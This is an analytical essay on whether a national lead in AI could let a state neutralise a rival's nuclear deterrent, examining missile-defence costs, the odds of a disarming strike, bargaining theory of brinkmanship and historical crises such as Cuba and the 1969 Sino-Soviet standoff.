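A missile defence may have to track hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes of launch. Pimpale calls present systems "grossly inadequate". The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Lalwani expects that they could stop a single missile but would be much less successful against a large salvo. Attacking missiles can also release decoys that imitate a warhead's heat and radar signature, and a decoy usually costs much less than another interceptor.

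AI might improve missile defense by helping to tell warheads from decoys and to design lighter interceptors. But a rival could spoil the training data by disguising what its missile tests look like. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and the possibility of smuggling a device into the country in advance.

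Pimpale accepts that intercepting weapons has always cost more than building them. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of neutralising an additional weapon with the cost of building it. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only ten cents per dollar, and building more interceptors would become worthwhile. Pimpale applies the same reasoning to satellites and underwater drones. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s and envisages around 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

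Pimpale's evidence for such a fall comes partly from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent. Both consist largely of desk work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what the companies sell, which includes materials, technicians and some engineering. He adds that components are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

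These figures support a smaller cost reduction than Pimpale expects. If AI made all the research, sales and administration free and changed nothing else, the companies would still pay 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so their products would become two to three times cheaper. A tenfold fall in cost would also require AI to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the direct costs. Some of that is possible, because direct costs include engineers' time and overpriced components. But a factory that makes 100,000 interceptors spreads the design cost over all of them, so research matters less and materials and assembly make up most of the cost.

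The larger problem is that Pimpale's argument assumes the rival's costs stay the same. If both countries have good AI and cut their costs tenfold, the interceptor falls to $1 million and the missile to $100,000, so the defender still spends ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. Defence becomes cheaper than attack only if AI cuts the leader's costs by a factor more than ten times as large as the rival's. The argument therefore applies much better to Russia, which Pimpale says has no significant AI industry, than to China.

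### How reliable would a disarming strike have to be?

Suppose a rival has 300 weapons and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 300 × (1 − p) weapons survive. The chance that none survives is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
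| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A 99 per cent success rate against each weapon would be extraordinary in almost any military operation, but here at least one weapon would almost certainly survive. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one weapon in 30,000 on average.

If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, which is Lieber and Press's figure, an attacker would need 600 warheads (two for each of the 300 weapons) to reach the second row of the table and 900 (three for each) to reach the third, even if it knew the position of every weapon. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the whole Chinese arsenal at about 600.

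The calculation treats the attempts to destroy each weapon as independent, but many failures would have a common cause. One flaw in the software that recognises trucks could hide all the trucks, and one method of deception could hide every submarine. For example, the attacker's system might have a 95 per cent chance of working as its designers believe, in which case it would destroy each weapon with probability 99.9 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the rival has found a way to fool the system, and that probability would drop to 80 per cent.

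On average about three weapons survive, much as they do with independent failures and a 99 per cent success rate. But the chance that none survives is now about 70 per cent instead of 5. There is also a 5 per cent chance that about 60 survive, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent. Shared failures can therefore make complete success more likely than independent failures would, but they also make failure much worse.

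An attacker would also have trouble estimating the chance of a shared failure. Thousands of trials against its own submarines and trucks would improve its estimate of the 99.9 per cent but add almost nothing to its estimate of the 5 per cent, because that figure depends on a trick the rival hasn't yet revealed.

Weapons carried on the same vehicle also survive or are destroyed together. Suppose that 200 of the 300 weapons are on five submarines, 40 on each, and the other 100 are on separate launchers. The attacker then has 105 targets instead of 300, and if it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all. But there is also about a 5 per cent chance that at least one submarine escapes with its 40 weapons.

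Pimpale thinks the whole scheme depends on missile defence stopping the warheads that survive. If three warheads survived without decoys, the US could fire 14 of its 44 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop them all, provided that the interceptors didn't share a fault. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, there would be 33 objects to hit, and about one of the three warheads would get through. The interceptors would stop about 24 of the 200 warheads that a single submarine might carry.

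### A lead of months and projects that take years

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months in 2026, and says it could easily reverse. He thinks a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the systems for a disarming strike, which is three to nine times as long as the present lead. By the time the satellites and interceptors were in place, the rival would have AI better than the leader had used to design them.

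Other estimates of building times are similar or longer. Pimpale says the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the American government's generous estimate of three years for its Golden Dome missile defence. Winter-Levy mentioned a proposal to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could speed up design, but Pimpale acknowledges that it can't speed up research indefinitely, because people eventually have to run physical experiments.

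The comparison isn't conclusive, because the lead could grow. AI that helps improve its successors would help the leading country most. Pimpale also suspects that the leading companies are close together partly because researchers move between them and take secrets with them, a flow that governments might stop. And a seven-month gap between models doesn't mean the rival's military is only seven months behind in using them.

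A short lead could also matter more for software than for hardware. A state that used AI to analyse intelligence it already collects would not need to launch any new hardware, and Winter-Levy thinks its rivals might not notice. A cyberattack on launch orders would not need a construction programme either. But the military would still have to test the system, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to trust it, and Winter-Levy expects that to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. The possibility of a brief, hidden advantage is one of the better reasons not to dismiss the argument that an AI lead could produce an advantage without historical precedent.

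### Which advantage is plausible?

Almost all these writers accept that an AI lead could bring non-nuclear superiority, and none argues that the important effect would be more warheads.

Damage limitation is also plausible, and Lieber and Press don't think it depends on an AI lead. In their Belfer Center brief, they describe better data processing as one of several trends that already make arsenals easier to attack. They don't say that mutual vulnerability is over. They think the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their forces, while weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could help an attacker with parts of the problem, but they doubt that it could solve all of them at once.

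Opinions differ on whether the ability to launch a disarming strike would be a new kind of advantage, and the answer depends on the target. Ludvik thinks the question isn't new for small nuclear powers, because the survival of small arsenals has always been uncertain. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that these states are significantly more susceptible. The attacker's odds are also better against a small arsenal. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 30 weapons, it has a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all.

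For China, the same post's answer is "probably not", even if the United States wins the race to AGI, because China has its own AI and could use it to keep an attacker uncertain. Russia has many more warheads but little AI, and the post predicts that it will lose influence through economic decline sooner than through a first strike. Pimpale finds it more plausible that the leading country could disarm either one, but only with a large enough lead and several years of building. Aschenbrenner's version and the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe both require superintelligence. Stefanick and Sanchez expect missile submarines, the hardest part of the arsenal to find, to survive for decades, but their forecasts concern technologies that people can already describe.

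## What does bargaining theory predict as one side becomes less vulnerable?

Engineering evidence can show, at most, how much harm a rival could still do. Predicting which side would give way also requires a theory of why states give way. The most exact such theory is bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about disputes in which both sides suffer if they fail to settle. It implies that as a challenger becomes less vulnerable, the predicted outcome changes little over a wide range and then changes sharply.

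### The highest risk a state will accept

Consider a state in a crisis that can end in three ways: the other side gives way, the state itself gives way, or events get out of control and lead to nuclear war. Let v be the state's stake, meaning how much better off it would be if it won than if it gave way. Let D be its war loss, meaning how much worse off a nuclear war would leave it than giving way. Giving way then counts as zero. If standing firm leads to war with probability r and to victory otherwise, the average payoff is:

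(1 − r) × v − r × D

The state should stand firm as long as this is not negative, so the highest risk it will accept is:

r = v / (v + D)

This is a way to quantify resolve. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Robert Powell (2003) derives a slightly more general version, in which a side also loses something by giving way.

Suppose a challenger demands something it would like but does not need, and values at 10. The defender values the same thing at 500, and either side would lose 1,000 from full nuclear retaliation. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. The table shows what happens if the challenger reduces its own loss.

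| Challenger's war loss | Highest risk the challenger accepts | Highest risk the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 33% |
| 500 | 2% | 33% |
| 100 | 9% | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 33% |

Cutting the challenger's loss by 90 per cent still leaves it far less resolute than the defender. Its resolve matches the defender's only when the loss falls to 20, a cut of 98 per cent. Removing another 1 per cent of the original loss raises its resolve to 50 per cent.

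The figure of 98 per cent depends on the stakes. The two sides are equally resolute when the ratio of the challenger's loss to the defender's equals the ratio of their stakes, which here is 10 to 500, or 2 per cent. A challenger that valued the prize at 100 would need to cut its loss by only 80 per cent to match the defender's resolve. One that valued it as much as the defender did would gain an edge from any cut. Nobody can measure such stakes precisely, so the example shows how the required cut varies with the stakes but can't be used to calculate it for a real rivalry.

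The result also depends on the formula treating a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20. A president might see these very differently, especially if the 2 per cent were the chance of a hidden flaw that would let much of the rival's arsenal survive. The example also keeps the defender's loss at 1,000 while the challenger's falls, and assumes that both sides face the same risk of war.

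The result also depends on the formula's measuring the war loss from the point of giving way. Suppose instead that the defender's loss of 1,000 is measured from its position before the crisis, and that giving way would already mean a loss of 500. War would then be only 500 worse than giving way, so the defender would accept a risk of 50 per cent, and the challenger would have to cut its own war loss by 99 per cent to accept the same risk. If the demand would bring down the defender's government, giving way might be almost as bad as war. Powell therefore concludes that a small nuclear state can generally deter the United States from overthrowing its regime, unless American missile defences are nearly perfect.

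### When both sides raise the risk

States in a crisis usually stop well short of their resolve, the highest risk they would accept. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which each side bids an amount of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the risk reached when the loser drops out. In one of his examples, a state has a resolve of 10 per cent and sees an even chance that its opponent's resolve is 10 per cent or less. It runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because bidding more would improve its chance of winning but not guarantee victory.

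The loser of a crisis also runs the risk of nuclear war, so a state that knows it will lose doesn't escalate. In Powell's model, there is therefore no crisis when it is clear which side is more resolute. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute one.

In the example, a fully vulnerable challenger would make no demand, and an almost invulnerable one would get its way at once. Crises would happen mostly between these extremes, where the two sides are closely matched, as Downes and Glaser's selection argument also implies.

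Powell used the model to study an American missile defence against a small nuclear state. In his version, a defence with effectiveness e would make the United States behave as if its war loss were (1 − e) × D. In the example above, a defence that was 95 per cent effective, the reported design requirement at the time, would raise the challenger's resolve to 17 per cent, about half the defender's. William Perry, a former defense secretary, thought that 80 to 90 per cent was achievable on the test range, which would raise the challenger's resolve to between 5 and 9 per cent. Powell likewise found that missile defence had little effect on whether the United States intervened, or whether its opponent resisted, until it was very effective.

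He also found that, as the defence improves, the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States rises before it falls. A better defence leads the United States to press harder and makes it less clear which side is more resolute. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises at first. The defence has to be virtually flawless before an attack becomes less likely than it would be with no defence. American leaders know how good the defence is, and accept more danger in return for a better chance of winning. By the same reasoning, an AI lead that removed most of a rival's ability to retaliate could improve the leading side's bargaining position but also put its cities in more danger.

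Powell adds that even if his theory is right, Cold War experience is a poor guide if the balance of resolve, or how clear that balance is, differs from what it was then.

### Where the main theorists fit

Schelling's account of brinkmanship describes the top row of the table, where both sides are fully vulnerable. If the defender can always inflict a loss of 1,000, a challenger that doubles its arsenal still accepts a risk of only 1 per cent. The extra weapons could help only by increasing the defender's loss, which is already about as large as it can be.

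Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that once both sides could retaliate, military superiority no longer guaranteed a decisive victory. But he also held that the fear of devastation would remain unless a state acquired a first-strike capability. His argument therefore doesn't apply if one side can launch a disarming strike, and anyone who uses it to dismiss an advantage gained through AI also has to show that AI could not make such a strike possible.

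Kroenig applies the formula's logic to every row. In his 2018 book, he defines nuclear superiority as suffering less than one's opponent would in a nuclear war, and argues that it makes a state willing to run more risk. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first. T. Negeen Pegahi, in the symposium by Goldgeier and colleagues, asks why the driver of the larger car would be more willing to die just because the repair bill would be smaller.

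Under the formula, both seem to have a point. If each side has a stake of 10 and their losses are 900 and 1,000, they accept risks of 1.1 and 1.0 per cent. The side with less to lose accepts more risk, as Kroenig argues, but the difference is so small that a slight misjudgement of the other side's stake would outweigh it. If the losses are instead 20 and 1,000, the risks are 33 and 1 per cent, and the effect is large.

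In his contribution to the symposium, Charles Glaser describes Kroenig's mechanism as standard bargaining theory, in which power and interests both affect the outcome. Under mutual vulnerability, an all-out war would be about equally ruinous for both sides, so only their interests differ. Outside that special case, Glaser agrees that a less vulnerable state bargains from a stronger position. He adds that the serious American-Soviet crises in Kroenig's data, such as Berlin and Cuba, came before mutual vulnerability had clearly set in. Those crises therefore can't show whether extra warheads help under mutual vulnerability.

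All of these theorists can accept that a nearly invulnerable state would bargain better. They disagree about the value of partial reductions in vulnerability, which depends on how much damage leaders think they could tolerate.

There is little direct evidence that leaders reason as Kroenig suggests. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir, near Kargil. India probably had enough material for more warheads than Pakistan, so Kroenig's theory would predict a bold response. Pegahi points out that India's leaders instead forbade their forces to cross the line. India's army chief then wrote that the nuclear question must have been on the leaders' minds, but that nobody raised it. The formula would explain this restraint if a modest lead in warheads hardly changed India's expected loss. The case is therefore evidence against the importance of warhead numbers, but it has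 little bearing on a state with almost nothing to fear.

### Conventional force and the risk of escalation

Standard accounts of brinkmanship give the balance of military strength almost no role. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk, in which a challenger that uses more force also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This seems to imply that a challenger would use more force if it became less vulnerable. Powell also found that a sharper trade-off makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox.

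Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that more force can sometimes reduce the risk. A longer war leaves more time for accidents, false warnings and attacks on command systems, and evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

n / (n + α / (p × (1 − p)))

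Here n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear escalation, and α measures how quickly conventional fighting tends to end the conflict. With the invented values n = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the risk of nuclear escalation is 9 per cent if the two sides are evenly matched and 0.4 per cent if one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning. Schram uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively.

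This suggests how an AI lead could help a challenger without affecting its rival's arsenal. The fully vulnerable challenger in the earlier example accepts a risk of 1 per cent. It would avoid an evenly matched war but might start one that heavily favoured it. This inference goes beyond Schram's results, because in his model only the defender chooses how heavily to arm. He also assumes that neither side cares enough about the dispute to launch a strategic nuclear strike on purpose, but a defender that was quickly losing something vital might do so.

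*Threading the Needle* (2025) makes the related argument that threatening a limited conventional operation can coerce a nuclear-armed state, but only if the operation could succeed without escalating further than the challenger wants.

### From shared risk to deliberate attack

Brinkmanship requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving way, and actions that raise the risk of reaching it. A challenger able to disarm its rival may prefer a nuclear attack to dropping its demand. In that case the first requirement is not met, and the challenger can threaten a deliberate attack.

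Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a condition for such an attack, as a contrast to a model of a race to build AGI. A first strike is worthwhile if the prize is worth at least:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike neutralises the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the loss from the nuclear war that follows if it doesn't, and I is a fixed loss that the attacker bears whether or not the strike succeeds. The formula comes from setting the average payoff of striking, π × V − (1 − π) × D − I, equal to the payoff of holding back, which is zero.

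Suppose that I is 0 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least 111. At 99 per cent, it has to be worth only about 10.1, slightly more than the challenger's stake of 10 in the example.

When I is zero, this is the resolve formula in another form. The challenger strikes if the chance of failure is no higher than V / (V + D), which for a stake of 10 is the same 1 per cent as before. In brinkmanship, the risk is that events get out of control, and either side can increase it, whereas in a first strike the risk comes from the weapons that the attacker misses. To deter the strike, the defender has to make it less likely to succeed, because making the crisis more dangerous is no longer enough.

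In the example, a small improvement in the challenger's capability, or in its confidence in that capability, could move the two sides from one of these contests to the other and change the kind of threat the challenger can make. If the challenger's expected loss is simply the chance of a failed strike multiplied by 1,000, that loss equals the defender's resolve when the chance falls to 2 per cent. A deliberate attack becomes worthwhile at about 1 per cent.

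A disarming strike, however, reduces the challenger's loss only if the challenger attacks first, whereas missile defence helps no matter how the war starts. If a crisis gets out of control because the defender launches, the challenger loses 1,000, less whatever its defences stop. Powell's calculation for missile defence therefore doesn't apply directly to a disarming strike. A state that relies on such a strike has a reason to use it early, before the danger grows.

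The defender would refuse the demand only if it thought the chance of an attack was below 33 per cent, so it would give way if it were sure the challenger would attack. If the strike would kill relatively few people, the attacker would lose less by carrying it out, so the threat would be more believable, but the defender would also have less to fear. If an attack would leave it only 100 worse off than giving way, the defender would accept a risk of up to 83 per cent.

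The fixed cost I becomes decisive as the chance of success approaches 100 per cent. It could include the political consequences that, in Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, make nuclear threats unconvincing even against states that can't retaliate. If a strike were certain to work, a challenger with a stake of 10 would attack if those consequences came to 5, but not if they came to 50. The forecast for a completely disarmed rival therefore depends heavily on a cost that nobody has measured.

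Tan's formula also assumes that the challenger loses nothing by waiting. If the challenger expected its AI lead to disappear, it would lose by waiting and might attack for a smaller prize, which is the logic of preventive war.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats every nuclear war as the same loss, a simplification Powell acknowledges, although one warhead on one city would do far less damage than hundreds. He also keeps each side's payoffs constant during a crisis and lets states decide when to stop but not how quickly the danger grows. In practice, leaders can slow or speed up a crisis, and their stakes may rise once they have committed themselves in public. The formula also takes the demand as given, although a stronger challenger might ask for more.

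Brinkmanship may be the wrong model for some crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* treats it as one of four models, alongside "staircase", "stability-instability" and "firestorm".

The formula also uses actual losses, while leaders act on the losses they expect. If an AI system secretly cut the challenger's war loss from 1,000 to 20, the challenger would accept a risk of 33 per cent, but the defender would still expect it to back down at 1 per cent. The defender would probably refuse the demand, and both governments could enter the crisis expecting to win.

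## Would fear of retaliation still decide the outcome?

No leader can judge from experience what losses to expect after a disarming strike, because none has experienced one. This uncertainty is one reason to think that fear of retaliation would persist despite an AI lead. Some of the other reasons would hold even if the rival really had lost its ability to retaliate.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

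Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that a president ordering a disarming strike would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons at another country, believing that none would be fired back. The armed forces would have to get thousands of steps right the first time without alerting the rival. They could test some parts. Flight tests measure a missile's accuracy, and each correct prediction of a truck's location is some evidence that a tracking system works. But they could not test the whole strike, because that would mean attacking every submarine, truck and silo at once.

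Winter-Levy also thought that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have much less idea of what would happen if another state won the AI race, or whether it would be so bad. A leader who has to choose between a failed first strike and a lost race may well prefer to lose the race.

But the target can't test its arsenal either, and it may give way to a capability that it merely fears. Brendan Green and Austin Long, whose research on tracking Soviet submarines Gavin cites, made a closely related point in *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017), an exchange of letters in *International Security*. They argued that an ability to limit damage can affect a crisis even if it might fail. The weaker side only has to believe that some chance of limiting the retaliation would make its opponent more willing to gamble at a desperate moment.

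On this reasoning, the target has to guess how confident the challenger is that a strike would work, which can differ from how well it would actually work. A president who trusted an AI system too much would frighten the target more than one who understood its weaknesses.

China's behaviour in 1969 suggests that fear alone may bring a country to negotiate without making it concede. According to Ruiz and Preble, Chinese leaders took the Soviet threat seriously only after Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said publicly on 27 August that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack. By October the leaders suspected that the arrival of a Soviet negotiating team might be cover for a strike. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Fear probably helped bring China to the talks, even though nobody had shown that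 a Soviet strike would succeed. But China also tested two nuclear devices in late September, and it made no concessions in the negotiations.

A target can also refuse the challenger's demand. The challenger must then carry out the untested strike or back down, as Khrushchev did over Berlin. The larger the demand, the more reason the target has to refuse and see whether the challenger will strike. The difficulty of rehearsing a disarming strike is therefore a good reason to doubt that a state would carry one out, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could win a modest concession by hinting at one.

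### Two cities or twenty

Kennedy's remarks about Cuba are some of the best evidence that even a few surviving weapons would matter a great deal to a president considering an attack. Ruiz and Preble quote him telling his advisers on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that even the missiles in Cuba, which the Americans thought numbered about two dozen, "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". The remarks help to explain why he did not attack. American superiority may still have helped him coerce the Soviet Union, because he demanded that it remove the missiles and it did, though he made concessions in return.

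Nuclear planners have never had a firm basis for saying how much damage is unacceptable. In the early 1960s McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American planners thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction), explain that the level was set mostly because further warheads would have added little damage, and was not an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Planners had also counted mainly blast damage. By later estimates that included fire, 70 of these warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American one.

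When Glaser and Fetter wrote, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 one-megaton weapons. By McNamara's standard, the United States could deny China an assured destruction capability by halving that force, which Glaser and Fetter said American forces could easily do. But with 39 one-megaton weapons, China would fall short of the standard and could still kill nearly a fifth of all Americans. The standard is therefore little help in predicting what a president would risk.

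The same estimate can be scaled down, roughly, to a few surviving weapons. If 40 of them kill a fifth of a population of 340 million, each kills about 1.7 million people on average. The first few, aimed at the largest cities, would kill more than the average, so two would kill over 3 million people and twenty over 34 million. Defenders of damage limitation are right that these outcomes are very different, but even the smaller one would kill more Americans than have died in all the country's wars.

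Glaser and Fetter accept that damage limitation might be feasible against China, whose arsenal was much smaller than the Soviet one. They recommend against pursuing it mainly because the United States has little need for it. American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, should be able to stop China from winning a major war in the region, and the risk of such a war turning nuclear further deters China. They weigh this small benefit against the expense, an arms race and greater danger in a crisis.

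Green and Long reply that a crisis with China would probably start because China thought its vital interests were at stake, not because it thought the allies were militarily weak. China would then try to show that it could bear more pain than the United States. Each side might destroy a few of the other's targets, or even cities. Green and Long argue that China could expect such an exchange to go only as far as the United States would tolerate, because the United States would come out of an all-out war as a "functioning, if brutalized, society" and China would not. That makes American nuclear threats more believable even if the chance of limiting the damage is uncertain. Their argument applies if the balance of nuclear capabilities affects how much risk states will run, but the letter doesn't try to prove that it does.

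Matthew Kroenig, who also contributed a letter to the exchange, debated the same question with Glaser in the 2019 symposium by Goldgeier and colleagues. Glaser said that being hit by one warhead is much worse than being hit by none, and ten much worse than one, but that the difference between tens and hundreds is probably illusory. He argued that once an attack had destroyed the big cities and the main ports, power systems and communications, the economy might collapse, and further warheads would add little damage. Kroenig questioned that threshold, arguing that millions of people would survive an attack with a hundred warheads and that officials have a duty to protect them from the next hundred.

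Kroenig's other evidence is that American governments kept worrying about the nuclear balance when the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 warheads. In 1979, when it had more than 20,000, the defence secretary told Congress it was important to target Soviet forces to limit the damage from a war. But governments may buy weapons for reasons that have little to do with bargaining. Ruiz and Preble cite Alexandre Debs, who suggests that because nobody could tell which nuclear policies worked, officials followed the accepted ones to avoid looking incompetent.

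This disagreement would matter much more if an AI lead left a rival such as Russia with a hundred deliverable warheads than if it left a rival with two or three. Glaser himself says that being able to destroy most of a small North Korean force would improve the American bargaining position. Even so, most demands are plainly not worth losing two or three cities, though a state that thinks it is fighting for its survival might accept that loss.

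Weapons that survive an attack also have to be able to fire. Green and Long note that a missile truck on the move has to refuel, rest its crew, coordinate with several support vehicles and report to headquarters at least occasionally. Each message gives an attacker a chance to find the truck, and the problem gets worse the longer the war lasts. Authoritarian governments also tend to keep tight control of their weapons. The Soviet procedure required three members of the high command to authorise a launch and two generals to produce parts of the code. If an attack killed enough of those people, some missiles might survive with nobody able to order their launch.

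### Who cares more

A nuclear-armed state may give way on lesser matters, but as Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours, it will run a serious risk of nuclear war to protect its territory or keep its government in power. Ruiz and Preble add that the state making a compellent threat usually wants something that is not vital to it. In the earlier numerical example, this difference in stakes offset most of the challenger's advantage.

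Caring more about the outcome gives a state leverage only if it can act on its determination. In a contest of brinkmanship, a determined defender is dangerous because it can raise the risk of a nuclear war that would hurt both sides. If it has no weapons left that can reach the challenger, it may still be willing to suffer a great deal, and that may mean the challenger wins only with heavy losses or gains nothing by winning, but the defender can no longer put the challenger's cities in danger.

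The difference in stakes might also be smaller in a crisis over AI. Suppose the leading state believes that a rival's AI programme would eventually threaten its own survival, and demands that the rival shut the programme down. Both governments would then think their survival was at stake, and the leading state would accept far more risk than it would over a disputed island.

A challenger could also keep each demand small, for example by asking first for the withdrawal of a few brigades and later for inspections of a few data centres. The target might not think resisting either demand was worth a nuclear war. But it would know that the challenger could still disarm it after it complied. Schelling thought compellence required an assurance that compliance would end the pressure, and a state with a reliable disarming strike would have great trouble giving one. The target might therefore treat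 a small demand as the first in a series that would end in the loss of its independence.

A target that loses its arsenal loses its best means of resisting but has more reason to resist. A challenger would probably do best with inherently limited demands, such as that the target withdraw from territory it recently seized, and worst with demands that would leave the target weaker in the next crisis.

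### Would a first strike still be unthinkable?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. Many scholars attribute this partly to a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using the weapons is wrong in itself as well as unwise. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders held back while only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and also because they didn't want to start another war or appear to be the aggressor. He expects such restraints to outlast many of the technical obstacles to a disarming strike, although he says leaders will differ in how strongly they feel them.

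The American nuclear monopoly is poor evidence of how strong these restraints are on their own, because the United States also had military reasons for caution. A president who decided against an attack may have thought it was wrong or doubted that he would win.

Pimpale suggests that a first strike with accurate, low-yield weapons could kill far fewer people, which might weaken the moral restraint if leaders believed it. A leader who judged the strike only by the number of deaths could argue that it was better than risking a larger war later. A strict taboo would still forbid the strike, because it rules out nuclear weapons however few people they kill. No government has faced a real choice between a nuclear strike with few deaths and a dangerous rival, so nobody knows which way of thinking would prevail. The taboo might not apply if an attacker disabled the arsenal with drones or cyberattacks,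 as in some of the superintelligence scenarios, because it would not have used a nuclear weapon.

A low death toll also depends on the strike going as planned. A warhead that explodes too close to the ground produces heavy fallout. Some command posts are in or near large cities, so striking them could kill many civilians. One surviving submarine could kill millions of people in the attacking country. If an adviser promised few deaths, the president would have to rely on another untested prediction.

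The diplomatic penalties that Sechser and Fuhrmann expect would depend less on the number of dead. A state that had disarmed Russia or China would alarm every other government, including its allies, because none could be sure it was safe. But governments can penalize only a state that needs something from them, and an AI lead large enough to make a disarming strike possible might also make the leading state less dependent on trade and allies.

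A target that relied on these restraints would be trusting its survival to the challenger's conscience or concern for its reputation. It might take that risk in a dispute over a modest demand, when a nuclear attack would seem wildly out of proportion. It would be less comfortable doing so if the challenger had already started a war, or if the challenger's leader had shown little concern for foreign opinion.

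### Technical dominance and political control

Winter-Levy argued that superior technology does not automatically let a state impose its political preferences. He noted that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite an unquestionable technological advantage, and he described the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

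In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States was trying to keep a friendly government in power against an enemy that could hide among the population and wait for the Americans to leave. That required controlling villages and roads for years. A state that could disarm a nuclear rival might instead demand one visible act, such as withdrawing an army or dismantling a missile force. It would be threatening a government with ministries, power stations and large cities, which has more to lose from bombardment than a guerrilla movement does. The United States also fought both wars without using nuclear weapons.

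Those defeats are better evidence about what would happen after the target gave in. Satellite images could show that the missiles were gone, but a ban on AI research would need inspectors and perhaps a government willing to enforce it on its own scientists. A challenger that wanted to choose its rival's rulers would face some of the problems that arose in Kabul, but in a much larger country.

North Korea has held out against far richer opponents, but it is a different kind of case because no one has disarmed it. It has nuclear weapons, and it had artillery within range of Seoul long before it built them.

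The Soviet threat to China is a closer comparison. Soviet officers worried that even a successful attack on China's nuclear forces would not make it yield. Ruiz and Preble quote Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet General Staff, who argued that a nuclear attack "would inevitably mean world war". He reasoned that a few weapons would hardly annihilate a country of China's size and that it would go on fighting. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, sent a similar message through a Pakistani air marshal, saying that China knew it was far behind in weapons but would fight a war that would "know no boundaries".

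This restraint did not depend on Chinese nuclear weapons, so even a perfect strike would not have removed it. An AI lead could weaken it if the lead also gave the challenger drone swarms that could stop an advancing army. The restraint would also matter less to the United States than it did to the Soviet Union, because the United States has no land border with Russia or China, though their armies could still reach American allies and bases.

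### What the case against superiority assumes

In a paper for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, Ruiz and Preble argue against the idea that nuclear superiority gives a state coercive power. They argue that effective deterrence requires only sufficiency, meaning a secure second strike, and that more weapons than that bring an arms race and no extra leverage. They conclude that in the four crises they examine, superiority could frighten an adversary but not compel it.

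Ruiz and Preble's central claim depends entirely on a state being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. They define survivability broadly, so a missile doesn't count as survivable if an enemy could disable it by cyberattack or shoot it down in flight. By that definition, a state that an AI-equipped rival could disarm no longer has a sufficient force, so the argument that sufficiency is enough doesn't apply to it. Kennedy's remarks depend on the same condition, since he was worried about missiles that could still be fired.

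The paper considers an "exquisite capability" that would let the United States strike without fear of retaliation, and acknowledges that it might allow a victory without fighting. It objects that advocates assume other nuclear powers would do nothing to avoid becoming this vulnerable. That may well be right, but it concerns whether a state could get such a capability, and doesn't explain why the capability would be useless to a state that had it.

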